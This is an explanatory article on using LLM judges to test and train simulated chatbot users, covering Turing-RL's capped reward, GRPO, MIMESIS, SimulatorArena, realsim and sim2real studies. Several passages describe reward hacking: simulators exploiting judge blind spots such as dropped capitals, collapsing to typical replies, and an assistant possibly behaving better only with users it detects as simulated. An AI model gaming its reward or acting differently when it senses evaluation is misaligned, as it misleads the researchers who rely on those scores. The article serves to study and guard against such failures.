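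Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. The judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that made the result look certain. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before using the same rates for both.

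The same formula can estimate how many of a simulator's replies people would take for human. To do this, the tester treats people's verdicts as the truth and measures how often the judge matches them, again on replies from the same simulator. Calculations by Lee and colleagues imply that, if the judge matches "human" and "generated" verdicts equally well, it has to match about 85% of each before the correction can give a better estimate than simply asking people about the same number of replies. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, people matched each other's verdicts less often than that.

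### What to report

A reader can interpret the result of a real-versus-generated test much more easily if the tester reports the following:

- the exact judge model and prompt, and everything the judge read besides the replies;
- accuracy on human and generated texts separately or, for pairs, the results in each order, including undecided verdicts;
- results for each generator, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated users and texts;
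- who the human judges were, how many judged each item, and how accurate they were individually;
- kappa between the judge and people on the same items, alongside kappa between people;
- the accuracy of a trained classifier on new texts, the generators it learned from, and the accuracy of a simple rule such as "pick the shorter message";
- for any corrected estimate, the uncorrected share, the judge's two accuracies, and the size and source of the calibration set.

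## Training or choosing a generator by the judge's verdict

A judge's mistakes matter more in training a generator than in testing one, because training changes the generator in whatever direction raises the score. A mistake that affects a few verdicts in a test can become part of how the generator writes after thousands of rewarded replies.

### From a verdict to a reward

Turing-RL, the simulator that Wang and colleagues trained this way, started as Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to reproduce real users' replies, with a short passage of reasoning before each one. They then switched to reinforcement learning, which repeats these steps on conversations from other users:

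1. The simulator reads a user's history, some notes on the user and the current conversation, and writes four candidate replies.
2. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each candidate with the real reply on the usual 1–7 scale, where a higher score means that the candidate seems more human.
3. A formula converts each score into a reward.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compares the four rewards. It makes the simulator more likely to write replies like the better candidates and less likely to write replies like the worse ones.

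The formula is:

reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

"What is the water cycle?", the generated reply in the rain example, scored 3 and so earned 0.33.

Wang and colleagues capped the score at 5 because of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. If the judge rates a simulator as much more human than real people, the simulator is probably exploiting a weakness in the judge, and this happened in their preliminary experiments.

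The cap doesn't fully remove the incentive to seem more human than the real user. A score of 4, where the judge can't tell the replies apart, earns 0.50, but a score of 5, where the candidate seems slightly more human, earns 0.67. GRPO amplifies this difference because it divides the differences between the four rewards by their standard deviation. If three candidates score 4 and one scores 5, the best one is reinforced exactly as strongly as if the other three had scored 1. The judge's scores stop affecting training only when all four candidates earn the same reward, for example because they all score 5 or higher.

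Wang and colleagues also penalise candidates that are much shorter or longer than the real reply. In the chat data, a candidate between 60% and 140% of the real reply's length incurs no penalty. One that is 30% as long loses 0.20, so even with a score of 5 it earns less than an unpenalised candidate with a score of 4. The penalty makes it harder to gain rewards through length alone, but ties the simulator to the length of one particular reply.

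### Results against a similarity reward

The main baseline was the simulator with the similarity reward. For that reward, a judge picked one to three key points in the real reply, scored how well the candidate covered them, and lowered the score for unsupported or irrelevant additions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the finished simulators and rated Turing-RL more human-like than the baseline on both chat and Reddit, by a wide margin on chat. Human readers preferred Turing-RL to the baseline only on chat. Training with the similarity reward did not make replies significantly more human-like than learning to copy real replies did. Turing-RL also matched the content of the real replies about as well as the simulator trained to match it, so it didn't become more human-like by ignoring what the user wanted to say.

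The researchers also tested the chat-trained simulators on 100 users from a collection of task-oriented conversations, such as arranging a ride.

| Simulator | Human-likeness (1–7) | Similarity to the real reply (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 3.27 | 0.18 |
| Similarity reward | 3.65 | 0.31 |
| Turing-RL | 3.86 | 0.32 |

On this unfamiliar material, training with the similarity reward improved human-likeness almost two thirds as much as Turing-RL did. All three averages are below 4, so the judge still leaned towards the real user.

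It isn't settled which reward works best in general. A third simulator, rewarded based on how much probability the model gave the real reply, did worse than the other two. But Wang and colleagues mention earlier research in which this kind of reward did better than judge-based ones, and their version left out one part of the original method.

### How a generator learns a judge's blind spots

The four candidates differ partly by chance, and training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common. In the rain example, the judge wrongly described the user as someone who types in lowercase. If it often makes this mistake, dropping capital letters will get higher rewards even for users who normally use them. The simulator will learn to drop them for everyone, and its scores will rise as its style moves further from the real users' style.

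The prompt tells the judge to penalise phrases such as "But wait" and "the real issue is", runs of sarcastic questions, and abbreviations such as "'em" when the user doesn't normally write that way. Wang and colleagues don't explain where these rules came from, but the rules look like corrections for tricks that earlier simulators had learned.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on a judge's rewards made a model assign lower probability to real human replies. Such a drop is a useful warning sign, since a simulator that becomes more like people should usually assign higher probability to their replies.

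Using a different judge for evaluation, as Wang and colleagues did, helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Models from the same family learn from similar data, and in the 2024 Turing test study GPT-4's mistakes were more like GPT-3.5's than like people's. If both judges treat missing capital letters as a sign of a human, a simulator that omits capitals to fool one will also fool the other, and the second score will be mistaken for independent confirmation.

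Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B come from different developers, so they are less likely to share mistakes. However, Sonnet applied the same three criteria as Qwen, the training judge. It could detect a simulator that exploited a quirk of Qwen, but would probably miss one that exploited a flaw in the criteria.

There is little direct evidence on how much judges' blind spots overlap. To measure this, a researcher could train a simulator against one judge, and have that judge, a related model, an unrelated model and people score its replies before and after training. If the training judge's average score rose by 1 point and the unrelated judge's by only 0.3, most of the gain would be specific to the training judge.

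Choosing among finished simulators carries a smaller version of the same risk. Suppose ten simulators all have a true win rate of 50%, and a tester measures each on 100 separate pairs. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, by luck alone. Retesting the winner on new pairs removes the luck, but if it won because of a blind spot in the judge, it will win again with the same judge.

### Training with many rewards

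*MIMESIS* describes a simulator that learned from many tasks instead of a single real-versus-generated verdict. Its training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the user's next message from 21.2 million examples of human conversation.
2. It trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent their messages and how they felt about the assistant's answers. From these it learned to write a private thought before each message.
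3. It went through reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

One of the 24 tasks taught the 13 awkward habits mentioned earlier. The simulator played a customer with one of these habits, such as continuing to ask for something that company policy doesn't allow. In a third of the examples it had no assigned habit, which probably helped to keep it from being difficult all the time. The reward was:

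reward = (2 × habit shown + 1.5 × timing + naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5

If each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation that sounds completely unnatural still gets 0.8 if it shows the habit at the right moment and fits the facts. The researchers halved the reward if the simulator described the habit instead of acting it out.

GPT-5.5 also served as a judge in SOUL, a benchmark of 23 simulation tasks on which the larger simulator scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9. The simulator's training had also included the benchmark's tasks. Its lead is less than one point, so it may rank first because it learned what GPT-5.5 rewards.

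The leading models on SimulatorArena typically have a good style score and a large Turing distance, as Claude Opus 5 does.

| Simulator | Writing style (1–5) | Interaction style (1–5) | Turing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.88 | 3.91 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 48.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest score for interaction style but is the easiest of the three to recognise. The interaction scores are effectively tied, while the Turing distances differ by more than 6 points.

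The two measures can disagree because a similarity score reflects the overall match, while a judge looking for the human needs only one reliable clue. A simulated student could match a real one in tone, vocabulary and message length but thank the tutor at the end of every message. It might score 4 out of 5 for style and still be easy to recognise. Removing that habit could greatly reduce the Turing distance but barely change the style score.

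### Why the most typical reply can win

Even a judge without obvious blind spots can reward the wrong thing if it is shown only one reply from each source at a time. Kang and colleagues point out that some human replies seem more human than others. A generator would therefore fool such a judge most often by always writing the reply that seems most human. Real people write all sorts of replies, so theirs score lower on average.

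For example, suppose half of real users respond to an answer with a short thank-you and the other half write something less usual. The judge rates the thank-you as more human, and the generator always writes one. In half the pairs, both replies are thank-yous and the judge picks at random. In the other half, it picks the generated thank-you over the real reply. The generator's win rate is 25% + 50% = 75%, even though it can't imitate half of the users.

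The cap in Turing-RL's reward adds to this problem. A simulator that scores 2 half the time and 6 half the time averages 4, but its average reward is 0.42, while one that always scores 4 gets 0.50. Varied replies will usually get varied scores, so the formula favours safe ones.

Kang and colleagues propose training a classifier on large numbers of real and generated replies and updating it every time the generator changes. A generative adversarial network works this way, with the generator and classifier learning in competition. In the example, the classifier would train on 100 generated thank-yous for every 50 real ones and learn that a thank-you has a one in three chance of being human. Unusual replies would then receive a higher reward. This incentive disappears only when the generator writes each kind of reply as often as people do.

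If an assistant in training can tell simulated users from real ones, it may learn to behave better only with the simulated ones. A classifier that uses the assistant's own internal activity could help remove the differences the assistant can detect.

Kang and colleagues measured variety, though they didn't test this proposal. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained as assistants. Each model wrote eight possible next messages for each conversation. The pretrained models' messages varied more and, as a group, were closer to the human messages. On MAUVE, a measure of how much two sets of text overlap, the pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 on three collections of conversations, and the assistant versions scored clearly lower.

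A judge could still tell the messages apart when the MAUVE score is high, because the measure relies on numerical summaries of each text. Kang and colleagues themselves warn that such summaries tend to capture what a message is about and miss how the writer expresses it.

Another method keeps most of the variety. A pretrained model writes several candidate replies, and an assistant model selects one without changing it. The MAUVE scores were almost the same as for the pretrained model alone. Selection by a model therefore doesn't have to make replies uniform, at least when the model only chooses from a limited set and doesn't train the generator.

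### Comparing whole distributions

A more direct way to find missing variety is to compare large collections of real and simulated conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* with a method called realsim. They collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 subject areas and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. They compared the two sets of conversations on eight features, including the users' aims, feedback, emotions, errors and message length.

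The table shows two of these features. The feedback distance is the smallest percentage of the simulated users' feedback labels, such as "explicit positive feedback", that would have to change to match the real users' mix. Each prompted model played both a generic user and one with a persona written for the task.

| User | Words per conversation | Feedback distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | |
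| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 to 412 | 25.4 to 27.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 418 to 524 | 45.3 to 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 to 2,102 | 27.3 to 27.5 |

The prompted simulators wrote two to fourteen times as many words as real users. They also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves, which makes them easier for a chatbot to help. The task-specific personas made all three models write even more.

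UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, was closest to people on most features. It had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues used. But it wrote too little and had a much narrower vocabulary than real users, while the prompted models' vocabulary was too varied.

Comparing average lengths can understate how much generated conversations differ from real ones. Gemma 3 with the generic persona wrote an average of 159 more words per conversation than real users. But to match the distribution of real lengths, its conversations would have to grow or shrink by an average of 209 words. The two numbers differ only if Gemma wrote too much in one part of the distribution and too little in another. For example, its longest conversations may have been shorter than the longest real ones.

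Unlike word counts, these comparisons also depend partly on a language model, because Liu and colleagues used one to label the users' aims, feedback and personal details.

### What happens when real people do the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. They combined four measures of behaviour with the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

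For most of the behaviour measures, the score is twice the smaller of the two values, people's and GPT-4o's, divided by their sum. For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 48%. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages but only 1% of GPT-4o's.

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to stay cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators, so a company that relied on simulated customers could overestimate how well its agent works. Simulators also rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again.

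*MIMESIS* reports a larger gap, with success rates of 82% to 84% when three leading models play the user. But it gives the same 63.6% for real users and describes the agent as GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.2. If the real-user figure comes from the earlier study, a better agent could explain part of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the differences by describing them in a persona prompt for GPT-5 mini. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tested. This small experiment suggests that correcting a few visible habits can make other behaviour less realistic. The human results are also limited because the participants were playing a role and had no real flight or order at stake.

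### Using verdicts and distributions together

A simulator can do well on every distribution measure and still be useless. If it answered each message with a random real user's message from another conversation, it would match real users almost perfectly in message length, spelling mistakes and politeness, but its replies would make no sense. A judge given the conversation would detect this immediately. The simulator that always says thank you has the opposite problem, since each reply fits its conversation and the fault is visible only across many conversations.

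In training, a researcher can use the judge's verdict as the reward and keep the distribution measures for choosing which version of the simulator to use. Suppose the judge's average score rises from 3.8 to 4.1 between two versions, while the share of messages that thank the assistant rises from 20% to 60%. If real users thank it in 15% of their messages, the earlier version is probably the better choice for testing an assistant. The researcher should also check some features that played no part in the reward or the prompt, because the simulator may have improved only on the features it was trained on.

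The final check depends on what the simulator is for. In *MIMESIS*, agents that trained with the new simulator scored 29.5 on average with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. This is evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but all nine test users were also language models. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.
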